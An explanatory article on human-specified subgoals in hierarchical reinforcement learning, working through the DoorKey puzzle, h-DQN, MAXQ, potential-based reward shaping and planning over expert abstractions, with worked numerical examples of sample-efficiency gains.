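# Human-specified subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning: do they speed up learning, and do they explain what the agent does?

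## What is a human-specified subgoal, and where does it sit in a learning agent?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, a program that learns from the results of its actions, works through a long task by pursuing intermediate goals. In some systems the agent finds these goals during training. A human-specified subgoal is one that a person picks beforehand, usually because they already know how the task breaks up.

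Researchers often claim two benefits for dividing a task this way. The survey *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hutsebaut-Buysse, Mets and Latré, 2022) presents hierarchy as a way to reduce the large amount of trial and error that learning agents need and to make systems more interpretable. For human-specified subgoals, the claims are that an agent reaches a given level of skill with less experience, and that people can understand its behaviour more easily when each stretch of it serves a named goal. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a subgoal could speed up learning but explain very little about what the agent does.

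### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions in each state. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

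$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$.

A small example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows how values can guide an agent. An agent stands in a corridor of three squares with a goal at one end, and the only reward is 1 for entering the goal. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the best achievable value is 1 on the square beside the goal, 0.9 on the next square and 0.81 on the farthest. An agent that knew these values could reach the goal by walking towards the higher ones.

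At the start of training, though, the agent has only guesses. One standard way to improve them is temporal-difference learning, for which Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, gives this rule:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $V$ is the current estimate, $s'$ the next state, $r$ the reward on arriving there and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the agent wanders about without reaching the goal. Every term in the bracket is zero, so the estimates don't change, however long the agent wanders. When it first reaches the goal, the rule raises only the estimate for the last state before the goal. Later visits carry the information back one state at a time. Many practical algorithms pass it back over several steps at once, but they still have nothing to pass back until the first reward arrives.

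This is the problem of sparse reward, which Murphy defines as a reward of zero for almost all states and actions. The agent has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best, and early in a sparse-reward task it does this almost at random.

### The DoorKey task

DoorKey is a small puzzle from Minigrid, a public collection of grid worlds for testing learning agents. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent starts in the same room as a key and must pick it up, unlock the door and reach a green square in the other room. The official documentation, Farama's *Door Key*, lists seven actions, but only five have an effect in this task: turning left, turning right, moving forward, picking up and toggling (which opens the door). The grid comes in sizes from 5×5 to 16×16.

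An agent that succeeds receives a reward of $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken} / \text{steps allowed})$, so finishing in half the permitted steps gives 0.55. It receives 0 for failing, and also for taking the key or unlocking the door. In the 8×8 version, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes it, the positions of the wall, door, key, agent and goal all vary between episodes (an episode is a single attempt, ending in success or timeout), so memorising a route does not help.

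Another reason random exploration does badly here is that two of the necessary actions work in very few states. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which includes its own version of the puzzle, points out that the pick-up action has an effect only in the very few states where the agent is correctly placed in front of the key. The action that opens the door works in just one state. A randomly moving agent has to take both actions in the right places and order, then still find the goal, while a person looking at the grid sees what to do in a second or two.

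What the person sees depends on the level of description:

| Level | What the description keeps | A solution at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | Which room the agent is in, and whether the way through is open | Open the way to the second room, go through, reach the goal |
| Objects | Where the agent stands in relation to key, door and goal | Go to the key, take it, go to the door, unlock it, go to the goal |
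| Movements | Exact position and direction | Turn left, forward, forward, pick up, turn right, forward, and so on |

Real systems mix these levels. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025) built a version of DoorKey with continuous movement, in which the agent drags the key with a magnet and travels for hundreds of steps without any reward. They described it in two simplified ways, both of which leave out the physics. Their "room" description keeps the rooms and doors and records only whether the agent is near an object, which combines the first two rows of the table. Their "grid" description divides the floor into cells and keeps the type and colour of each object, so it is closer to the level of movements.

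### Subgoals, subtasks and the two policies

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, define a subgoal as the goal state of one of the subtasks that make up a task. This definition is slightly too narrow for DoorKey, where "holding the key" is true of many states because the agent can hold it anywhere in the room. A subgoal is therefore an intermediate state or condition that the agent should reach on the way to the final goal, and a subtask is the smaller learning problem of reaching it.

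Subgoals are usually ordered. In DoorKey the order is total, since the agent must hold the key before it can unlock the door. If the door had two locks and the room had two keys, the agent could collect the keys in either order, so the order of the subgoals would be partial. Okudo and Yamada allow for both kinds but use only total orders in their experiments.

A hierarchical agent divides its decisions between two policies. The high-level policy uses the state to choose the next subgoal, such as "hold the key", and the low-level policy chooses the turns and steps to reach it. A flat agent has a single policy that maps states directly to actions. The division shortens the problem for the high-level policy. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, that hundreds of elementary steps may shrink to a handful of high-level decisions.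 The high-level policy can be learned, but it can also be a planner or a fixed list of subgoals written by a person, in which case the agent learns only how to reach each subgoal.

There are two common ways to build the lower level, one of which uses options. An option is a reusable behaviour with three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy, and a rule for stopping. A "fetch the key" option for DoorKey could start in any state where the key is still on the floor and stop once the agent holds the key. An "unlock the door" option could start only in states where the agent has the key, so the starting sets can enforce the order of the subgoals. Designers often also limit the number of steps, so that an option ends even if it never reaches its subgoal.

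The alternative is a single goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which takes the current subgoal $g$ as an input along with the state. Walking to the key and walking to the door require much the same skill, which one policy can learn once but separate options must each learn afresh. Jewett and Saisubramanian chose a goal-conditioned policy for this reason. A rival method they tested learns a separate policy for every move between abstract states, and on their randomly generated environments it needed more options than could fit in memory. An advantage of options is that a designer can inspect or replace one without changing the others.

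A subgoal can also be used without a second policy. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) adds two hand-chosen subgoals to the reward function for DoorKey, giving the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door, and 1 for reaching the goal. An agent trained this way may be flat. In that case, the person's knowledge affects training, but the trained agent has no component that holds a current subgoal, which matters to anyone who wants to explain its actions by naming one.

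### What a person may supply

The least demanding input is a list of states. Okudo and Yamada asked ten people to mark two subgoals each on a map of four connected rooms, and then two more on the board of a pinball-like game. None of the ten had expertise in choosing subgoals for these tasks. On the four-room map, they tended to click on the hallways between rooms. This kind of input is attractive because nobody has to steer the agent, and a person who can't control a fast-moving ball may still know which gap it has to pass through.

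A designer can go further and supply an ordered set of subtasks, with some control over how they fit together. Klissarov and colleagues describe two older frameworks that allow this. In MAXQ, the designer writes out a hierarchy of subtasks, and the agent learns how to carry out each one. In Hierarchies of Abstract Machines, the designer writes a partial program, and the agent learns how to fill in the gaps. For example, the program might require the agent to carry an object to a door once it has picked one up, but leave open which object to pick up.

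People can also specify subgoals by labeling demonstrations. Someone records successful attempts at the task and marks when one subgoal ends and the next begins, such as when the agent has the key or when the door is open. These recordings contain far more information than two clicks on a map, since they also show how to get from one point to the next. But they take more effort to produce and require a person who can perform the task.

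With a symbolic model, the expert writes a simplified version of the task instead of listing subgoals. In the work of Jewett and Saisubramanian, this version consists of abstract states, abstract actions, a rule for what each action does and a reward. The expert also supplies a mapping from real states to abstract ones. A planner solves the simplified task and uses the next abstract state in its solution as the current subgoal. If the key is in a different corner, the planner produces new subgoals without further input from the expert. The subgoals still count as human-specified because the expert chose the abstract states they are drawn from.

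Finally, people can specify subgoals in ordinary sentences. Okudo and Yamada asked five people without a computing background to type how they would teach a robot arm to pick up a box and move it, as if they were teaching a child. All five gave the same two subgoals: reach a position from which the arm can grasp the object, then grasp it. Sentences are easy to write but leave things out. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) specifies DoorKey with the instruction "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", together with a function that checks whether the agent is on the goal square. The instruction omits picking up the key, so a person or a program, such as a language model, has to supply that step. The more of the decomposition a program supplies, the less accurate it is to call the subgoals human-specified.

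### Subgoals that the agent discovers

Much of the field tries to find subgoals without a person's help. One group of methods looks for bottlenecks, small sets of states through which the agent must pass to reach a larger region. Klissarov and colleagues give a doorway and a key as examples. An early method by McGovern and Barto, from 2001, compares successful and unsuccessful attempts and picks out states that occur only in the successful ones. Another method treats states as points in a network, linked when the agent can move from one to the other in a single step, and finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal would disconnect the start from the goal. In DoorKey, both methods could plausibly find the subgoals a person would have named.

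These methods need data, however. Comparing attempts requires some successes, which an agent with a sparse reward lacks. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent, so it is worthwhile mainly when the agent can reuse the hierarchy on many tasks. A person's subgoals are available before the first episode and already have names, whereas a discovered subgoal may be a point in a network's internal representation that is hard to put into words. But a person can be wrong about the task, and a poorly matched decomposition can slow learning.

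### Measuring sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a stated level of performance. One measure, time to threshold, counts the episodes or steps until the agent first reaches a set standard, such as success in half of its attempts. Another, score at a fixed budget, compares agents after the same amount of training. Many studies also report final performance, the level at which the agent stops improving. Final performance measures the quality of the result rather than sample efficiency, but it is a necessary check on the other two measures.

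These measures can disagree. Take two imaginary agents learning DoorKey, with the following success rates:

| Episodes of training | Agent A (with subgoals) | Agent B (flat) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 75% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 98% |

A reaches a 50% threshold at least twice as fast as B, but only B reaches 85%, which it does by episode 5,000. A does better on a budget of 2,000 episodes, while B does better on a budget of 5,000 and has the better final performance. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Klissarov and colleagues write that hierarchical agents typically give up some performance for better sample efficiency, so a study that reports only an early threshold will tend to make them look better than they are.

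Rankings also shift in real data. In Okudo and Yamada's robot-arm experiment, one agent trained with randomly generated subgoals and another with none, each for 200 epochs (an epoch is a batch of episodes). Both reached a 20% success rate after about 27 or 28 epochs. The agent without subgoals reached 40% sooner, in 57 epochs against 87, and 60% in 110 against 175. At 80% the two were nearly level, at 187 and 185. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they don't establish which agent learns faster. The 80% figures are especially doubtful because a third method in the same comparison averaged exactly 200 epochs with no variation, which suggests that runs that never reached the threshold were counted as 200. The averages of 185 and 187 may therefore consist largely of failed runs.

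The unit used to measure learning speed matters too. A failed DoorKey episode runs until the time limit, while a successful one ends early, so a slow learner takes more steps per episode than a fast one, and counting episodes understates the gap between them. All of these measures also leave out the person's time. Clicking on two hallways takes a minute, but writing an abstract model or recording and labelling demonstrations may take days. An agent that learns from recordings also benefits from experience that isn't included in its own episode count.

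## How does a person's subgoal enter the learning algorithm?

A designer can connect a list of subgoals, such as "hold the key, unlock the door, reach the green square", to the learning rule through the reward, through the way the agent stores its value estimates, or through an extra input to the policy. Some of these methods use the subgoals only during training, and others leave the trained agent with a current subgoal that a program can read while the agent acts.

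Most of the methods learn action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step, Q-learning, the standard rule, computes a target $y$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action $b$. It then moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards this target:

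$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

Like temporal-difference learning of state values, this rule has nothing to pass back in DoorKey until the agent first reaches the green square.

### A reward for each subgoal

One remedy is to reward the agent for reaching subgoals and to keep this subgoal reward separate from the real reward. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) does this with an agent called h-DQN, which has two neural networks. The high-level network estimates $Q_2(s,g)$, the real reward the agent will collect if it pursues subgoal $g$ from state $s$. The low-level network estimates $Q_1(s,a;g)$, the subgoal reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing $g$. An internal critic checks whether the agent has reached $g$ and issues the subgoal reward.

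On DoorKey, the algorithm would run like this:

1. The high-level policy picks a subgoal, say "hold the key". At the start of training it picks at random.
2. The low-level policy takes the state and the subgoal as inputs and chooses a turn, a step or a pick-up.
3. The critic returns 0 after each action until the agent has the key, and then 1. The program updates $Q_1$ with these rewards.
4. Once the agent has the key, or the episode ends, the program adds up the real reward collected on the way and updates $Q_2$. If the episode is still running, the high-level policy picks again.

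Suppose the agent picks up the key in its first episode and then runs out of time. A flat agent learns nothing from this, because the environment's reward was 0 throughout. In h-DQN, the low-level policy receives a reward of 1 for the pick-up, so with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate for that action rises from 0 to 0.1, and later visits raise the estimates for the steps before it. The high-level policy has still learned nothing. Like the flat agent, it needs a first success, but it searches among a few orderings of three subgoals rather than long sequences of turns and steps.

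The update for $Q_2$ must account for subgoals that take different amounts of time. For a subgoal that took $N$ steps, Kulkarni and colleagues add the real rewards from those steps to $\gamma \max_{g'} Q_2(s_{t+N}, g')$, which discounts the future once per subgoal, however long it took. *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Leung, Shen and colleagues, uses $\gamma^N$ instead, so a subgoal that takes 50 steps discounts later rewards more than one that takes five. This favors quicker routes when the high-level policy chooses subgoals.

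Kulkarni and colleagues tested h-DQN on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to fetch a key before opening a door. Their subgoals were objects on the screen, such as ladders, doors and the key. A custom-built detector proposed the objects, and the low-level network received an image mask marking the chosen one. For about 2.3 million steps, the program picked subgoals at random so that the low-level policy could learn to reach some of them. Both policies then learned together for another 2 million steps. The agent ended up with around 400 points per episode, the value of the key and the door, while a plain deep Q-network scored 0. The researchers had supplied only the idea that objects are worth reaching, so the agent had to learn which objects to reach and in what order.

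That freedom causes a problem in DoorKey. If the high-level policy picks "unlock the door" at the start, the subgoal stays in force until the agent achieves it or the episode ends, and the agent can't achieve it without first finding the key unprompted. Leung and colleagues address this by having the designer draw a graph of which subgoals may follow each subgoal. They used it on a Minigrid puzzle with two keys and two doors, where either matching pair leads to the goal. The high-level policy may choose only subgoals that the graph allows next, so it never selects an open door as a subgoal before the agent has a key, but it still has to learn which pair gives the faster route. In ordinary DoorKey the graph would be a single chain with one permitted subgoal at each point, so the high-level policy would have nothing to learn.

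Their algorithm also learns from reaching the wrong subgoal. If the agent picks up the yellow key while pursuing the green one, the program ends the subtask and credits the high-level policy with the yellow key. It also stores a second copy of the low-level experience with the yellow key as the target, so that the failed attempt becomes a successful one. As the agent gets better at reaching a subgoal, the program reduces the share of random actions the agent takes while pursuing it. When exploring, the program favours subgoals that the agent still reaches unreliably.

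Both systems have a current subgoal at run time. The subgoal rewards stop when training stops, but the low-level network can't produce an action without a subgoal as input, so the high-level policy must keep supplying one. Kulkarni and colleagues print screenshots of a test run with the current subgoal marked in red. In that run the high-level policy first chose the key, and the agent ran into a skull and died. The policy then chose a ladder, the key and the top-right door, and the agent reached all three.

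### Splitting the value function along a task tree

MAXQ, which dates from around 2000, uses the designer's subtasks to organise the value estimates themselves. As Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, defines it, a subtask has three parts: a test for when it stops, a list of the actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward that grades the states in which it can stop. For DoorKey, a designer might write this hierarchy:

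| Subtask | What it may use | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Root | GetKey, OpenDoor, ReachGoal | The agent is on the green square |
| GetKey | Navigate(key), pick up | The agent holds the key |
| OpenDoor | Navigate(door), toggle | The door is open |
| ReachGoal | Navigate(goal) | The agent is on the green square |
| Navigate(target) | Turn left, turn right, forward | The agent is at the target |

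Three of the subtasks share Navigate. While Navigate runs, the agent can't try to pick up or toggle anything, so the hierarchy also rules out a lot of pointless exploration.

MAXQ then divides each action value into two terms. If the agent is working on subtask $i$ in state $s$ and is considering a child $a$, which may be a smaller subtask or an elementary action, then

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

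The first term, $V(a,s)$, is the reward the agent can expect while $a$ runs. The second, $C(i,s,a)$, is the completion value, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect after $a$ ends and before its parent $i$ ends. If $a$ is itself a subtask, $V(a,s)$ splits in the same way, and so on down to a single movement.

Some numbers make this easier to follow. Let each action cost 1 and the green square pay 20, as in the taxi puzzle that Dietterich uses, and ignore discounting. Suppose the agent needs four actions to get to the key, one to pick it up, six to get to the door, one to open it and five to get to the goal. That makes 17 actions, so the starting state is worth $20 - 17 = 3$. MAXQ stores this value in four pieces:

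- The first movement is worth −1.
- Completing Navigate(key) after that movement is worth −3.
- Completing GetKey after Navigate(key) is worth −1, for the pick-up.
- Completing Root after GetKey is worth $-6 - 1 - 5 + 20 = 8$.

The sum is $-1 - 3 - 1 + 8 = 3$, as it should be. The position of the green square affects only the last term, so the estimates for Navigate(key) and GetKey don't need to depend on it.

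The agent learns each piece from its own experience. In the basic version of the algorithm, when a child $a$ stops after $N$ steps in state $s'$, the program moves $C(i,s,a)$ towards $\gamma^N V(i,s')$, the discounted value of continuing the parent $i$ from there. For an elementary action, the program moves $V(a,s)$ towards the reward just received. To find the value of a subtask, it searches down the hierarchy for the child with the highest $V + C$.

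The pseudo-reward matters when a subtask can stop in several places. Dietterich gives the example of a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. Each move gives a reward of −1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If the designer gives both exits a pseudo-reward of 0, the Exit subtask learns to use whichever door is nearer. A robot one step closer to the lower door will go through it, saving one move inside the room but adding four in the next. The resulting policy is recursively optimal, meaning each subtask is solved as well as possible on its own, given the solutions of the subtasks below it. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the same hierarchy permits the better policy of always using the upper door. Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower would fix the problem, but a designer who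 knew those values would already have solved a good part of the task.

*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) traces this to a missing third term, the reward that arrives after the parent subtask has finished. ALisp, a rival framework, also learns this term, so it can find the hierarchically optimal policy. However, the term may depend on almost everything else in the task, which makes it hard to learn. DoorKey has a mild form of the two-door problem because the agent can pick up the key from any free square next to it, and the nearest of these squares may be on the side away from the door.

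Designers can make worse mistakes with the stopping tests. If the subtask for the second room counts walking out of the room as a proper finish, the quickest way to finish from most squares is to walk out. Dietterich points out that the robot will then go back and forth between the rooms forever.

A trained MAXQ agent normally runs with a current subgoal. The program keeps a stack of the subtasks in progress, such as Root, GetKey, Navigate(key), and removes each one when its stopping test is met. Pseudo-rewards are not used after training. Dietterich also describes a second way to run the same agent, in which the program searches the whole hierarchy again at every step and takes the elementary action at the end of the best branch. This can give a better policy because the agent no longer has to finish a subtask that has stopped being worthwhile. A program could still report the winning branch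 at each step, but the agent may switch to a different branch at the next step.

### Shaping the reward with a potential

A designer may prefer to keep a flat agent and add bonuses to its reward, but the agent may then learn to collect the bonuses instead of reaching the goal. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate this with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 at its destination. With a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back still loses 1. Each trip forward and back gains 1 point, so the best policy never reaches the destination. The slides also quote a real case from 1998, in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

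Potential-based reward shaping avoids this by charging the agent for losing progress. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such an addition never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The DoorKey bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the door lack this guarantee, but they probably do little harm because every route to the goal collects both.

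The reason shows up when one adds the bonuses over an episode. For three steps, with each bonus discounted to the start, the sum is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the general case. If an episode of $N$ steps has return $U$ without shaping, its return with shaping is

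$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the episode began, so it shifts the return of every policy equally. The term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ is a problem because the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states, where the first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaped reward is 109.9 for entering the first and 990 for entering the second, so the agent learns to prefer the state that gives no reward.

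The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including at time-outs. If a DoorKey episode runs out of steps while the agent is standing in front of the door, its final potential must be zero, even though the same state keeps its usual potential when an episode continues past it.

Okudo and Yamada turn a person's subgoals into a potential by counting them:

$$\Phi(s) = \eta \times (\text{number of subgoals reached so far})$$

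Here $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the bonus. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.01$, and two DoorKey subgoals, holding the key and unlocking the door. The table follows an impossibly short episode of five steps, leaving out the real reward at the goal:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward $F$ | $F$ discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves forward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
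| Picks up the key | 0 | 0.01 | +0.0099 | +0.009801 |
| Moves forward | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0001 | −0.000098 |
| Unlocks the door | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.0098 | +0.009509 |
| Reaches the goal, episode ends | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.019212 |

The last column adds up to zero, so the agent gains nothing from the subgoals over a whole episode. Shaping changes the timing of the reward. The first time the agent picks up the key, its estimate for that action rises at once, long before it has seen the goal. After that, it loses 0.0001 on every step without further progress (0.0002 once it has unlocked the door).

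It matters that the potential counts the subgoals reached so far. If the designer instead gives a potential of 0.01 to one state, such as standing in the doorway, and 0 to all others, the agent gets +0.0099 for stepping into the doorway. When it leaves on the next step, the added reward is $0.99 \times 0 - 0.01 = -0.01$. Discounted by one step, that is −0.0099, which cancels the entire bonus. The potential is then no higher beyond the doorway than in front of it. With the counting potential, the agent also loses the bonus, as the telescoping sum requires, but more slowly. If it wanders without reaching another subgoal, it takes 69 steps to lose half. The problem with the single-state potential arises when the subgoal is a place. "Holding the key" stays true as the agent walks on, so a potential attached to that condition lasts without counting.

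Counting subgoals predates Okudo and Yamada's work. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which the agent had to collect numbered flags on a grid in order, and the potential rose with each flag. The state in that experiment included a record of the flags collected. On a map of rooms, the agent's position alone does not show whether it has already been through a certain hallway. The telescoping sum still holds, since it works for any numbers attached to the moments of an episode. But if the learner's state leaves out the count of subgoals reached, the same move from the same square will earn different rewards on different occasions, and the learner cannot detect why.

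The guarantee is about the best policy, not how fast the agent learns it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows how much the effect of shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates. It cites a proof that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial action values and then learning from the original reward. A person's subgoals then amount to a first guess that states with the key are worth a little more than states without it, and the rest of the initial values can outweigh that guess. In the DoorKey example, suppose every action value starts at 1 instead of 0. After the first pick-up, the update target is $0.0099 + 0.99 \times 1 = 0.9999$. This is below 1, so the estimate for picking up the key falls, and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried yet.

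Müller and Kudenko saw the same effect on a 25×25 grid, even though they used the true optimal values as the potential, which is the best guidance a potential can give. With initial action values of 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps, while with initial values of 0 it learned quickly. They suggest shifting the potential of all non-final states by a constant to correct the mismatch. But the potential of final states must stay at zero, so the shift creates a jump in potential on the last step, which can attract the agent to any final state or drive it away from all of them.

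The scale of the potential also matters. With $\eta = 1$, the potential just before the DoorKey goal is 2, and the agent loses all of it on the last step. The real reward there is at most 1, so the first time the agent reaches the goal, its estimate for the final move goes down. Enough training would correct this, but until then the shaping steers the agent away from the goal. Müller and Kudenko show that if the initial estimates are zero, the potential has to stay below the reward for reaching the goal. The designer therefore has to choose $\eta$ carefully too. In a follow-up, *Learning Potential in Subgoal-Based Reward Shaping*, Okudo and Yamada (2023) explored learning the potential.

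With reward shaping alone, the subgoals are used only during training, and deleting the list afterwards would not change how the agent acts. A program could count the subgoals the agent has reached and display the next one, but that label would not affect which action the agent chooses.

### Planning over an expert's abstraction

The method of Jewett and Saisubramanian, which they call Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping, uses a person's knowledge twice, once as a potential and once as an input to the policy. Given the expert's simplified model and the mapping $\phi$ from real states to abstract ones, the algorithm works as follows:

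1. At the start of an episode, a planner solves the simplified model. In their experiments it finds the cheapest path from each abstract state to the goal.
2. At each step, the program maps the current state $x$ to its abstract state $\phi(x)$ and looks up the next abstract state on the best path. This is the current subgoal.
3. The policy takes the real state, the subgoal and a description of the task as inputs, and chooses an action.
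4. The program computes the potential before and after the action, where the potential is the value of the abstract state in the simplified model. It adds $\gamma\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$ to the real reward.
5. A standard learning algorithm updates the policy with this shaped reward.

If the agent drifts off the planned path, the planner finds a new one from wherever the agent is.

Here is a plan for DoorKey in the spirit of their "room" description, with an assumed cost of 1 for each abstract action:

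| Abstract state | Current subgoal | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| In the first room, near nothing | Be near the key | −6 |
| Near the key | Hold the key | −5 |
| Holding the key | Be near the door | −4 |
| Holding the key, near the door | Have the door open | −3 |
| Door open | Be in the second room | −2 |
| In the second room | Be at the goal | −1 |
| At the goal | None | 0 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, getting near the key earns $0.99 \times (-5) + 6 = 1.05$. Staying in the first abstract state earns $0.99 \times (-6) + 6 = 0.06$ per step, so the agent receives a small positive reward for making no progress. This is the reverse of what happens with the counting potential, because these potentials are negative. The extra reward does no lasting harm, since the telescoping sum still applies.

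The guarantee requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends (Grześ's condition). It is zero at the goal, but time-outs are harder to handle. If an episode timed out in the first abstract state, setting the potential to zero there would earn the agent +6 on the last step even though it had made no progress. Jewett and Saisubramanian's pseudocode has no special rule for time-outs and uses the abstract value throughout. That probably makes learning easier, but the proof then does not strictly cover episodes that time out.

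The expert also has to draw the abstraction carefully. In Jewett and Saisubramanian's continuous world, a door is thinner than a grid cell, so the door's cell includes floor on both sides. If that cell were one abstract state, it wouldn't show which side of a locked door the agent was on, and the planner might set a subgoal the agent couldn't reach. The researchers therefore assigned the floor on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell.

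A hierarchy usually limits what an agent can learn, as the two-door example showed for MAXQ. Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that theirs doesn't, provided that the learning algorithm converges to the best policy. The subgoal is a fixed function of the state and the task, which the policy already receives, so adding it as an input doesn't rule out any behaviour. The shaping doesn't change the best policy either. With unlimited training, the agent would therefore learn the best policy even with a badly wrong abstraction, though the abstraction could slow learning a great deal.

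The proof works because the policy is free to ignore its subgoal. In h-DQN, the low-level policy earns reward only for reaching the subgoal that the high-level policy chose. Here, it earns the real reward plus a bonus for reaching any abstract state of higher value, whether or not that state was the current subgoal. For comparison, Jewett and Saisubramanian trained an agent with the same shaping but without the subgoal input. It came close to the full method on DoorKey but did worse than the full method on more varied tasks.

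A current subgoal exists at run time, since the planner keeps running and the policy keeps receiving its output. But it may poorly describe what the agent is doing. Jewett and Saisubramanian note that their agents can slip through a partly open door before the abstraction counts it as open. The subgoal is then still to open the door, even though the agent is already on its way into the second room.

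## Why should subgoals reduce the experience an agent needs?

Subgoals can reduce the experience an agent needs by dividing a long task into shorter ones and by letting the agent reuse in one place what it learned in another. A small calculation separates these two gains. In *Online Learning and Planning in Cognitive Hierarchies*, Hengst, Pagnucco and colleagues (2023) describe a simulated robot that has to cross a building of five rooms with 90 states each, or 450 in total. They assume that the experience needed to learn grows with the square of the number of states, based on Koenig and Simmons's 1993 analysis of grid worlds.

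| What the agent learns | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole building at once | 450² | 202,500 |
| Each room separately, plus a route between rooms | 5 × 90² + 5² | 40,525 |
| One room, reused five times, plus a route between rooms | 90² + 5² | 8,125 |

Splitting the building into rooms reduces the experience the agent needs by a factor of five, and reusing skills across rooms reduces it by about another factor of five. Splitting works whenever the agent can treat each room as a separate task. Reuse also requires the rooms to be alike, and in this building they differ only in their doorways and in which one contains the goal. An agent can reuse less in DoorKey because it fetches the key once and unlocks the door once, although it can use the same walking skill for both.

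The calculation leaves out the number of destinations. To be useful in every room, the robot must know the way to six possible doors and the goal. Hengst and colleagues' robot works out all seven routes from one learned model of how it moves, so the additional routes require little more experience. If an agent learned each route by separate trial and error, the total for a single room would be 7 × 90² = 56,700, and the overall saving would shrink from 25-fold to less than fourfold. Without reuse across rooms, the total for five rooms with seven destinations each would be 283,500, more than the flat agent needs.

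### How far a reward has to travel

Splitting a task also shortens the distance over which the learning rule has to pass a reward back. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) analysed this effect for a flat agent that receives a bonus at each subgoal. They counted sweeps of value iteration, a procedure that requires knowing the environment's rules in advance. Each sweep updates every state's value from the values of its neighbours, so if all values start at zero, the reward moves back one step per sweep.

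Their example is a 4×4 grid with walls, where the start is eight steps from the goal. With a reward only at the goal, the program needs eight sweeps before an agent can follow the values from the start to the goal. Zhai and colleagues then placed bonuses at two gates along the route, so that values spread backwards from both gates and the goal at the same time. The gates divide the route into stretches of at most three steps, so three sweeps are enough. In general, the number of sweeps falls from the length of the whole route to the length of its longest stretch. In a DoorKey layout where the agent needs five actions to get the key, seven more to open the door and five more to reach the goal, it would fall from 17 to 7.

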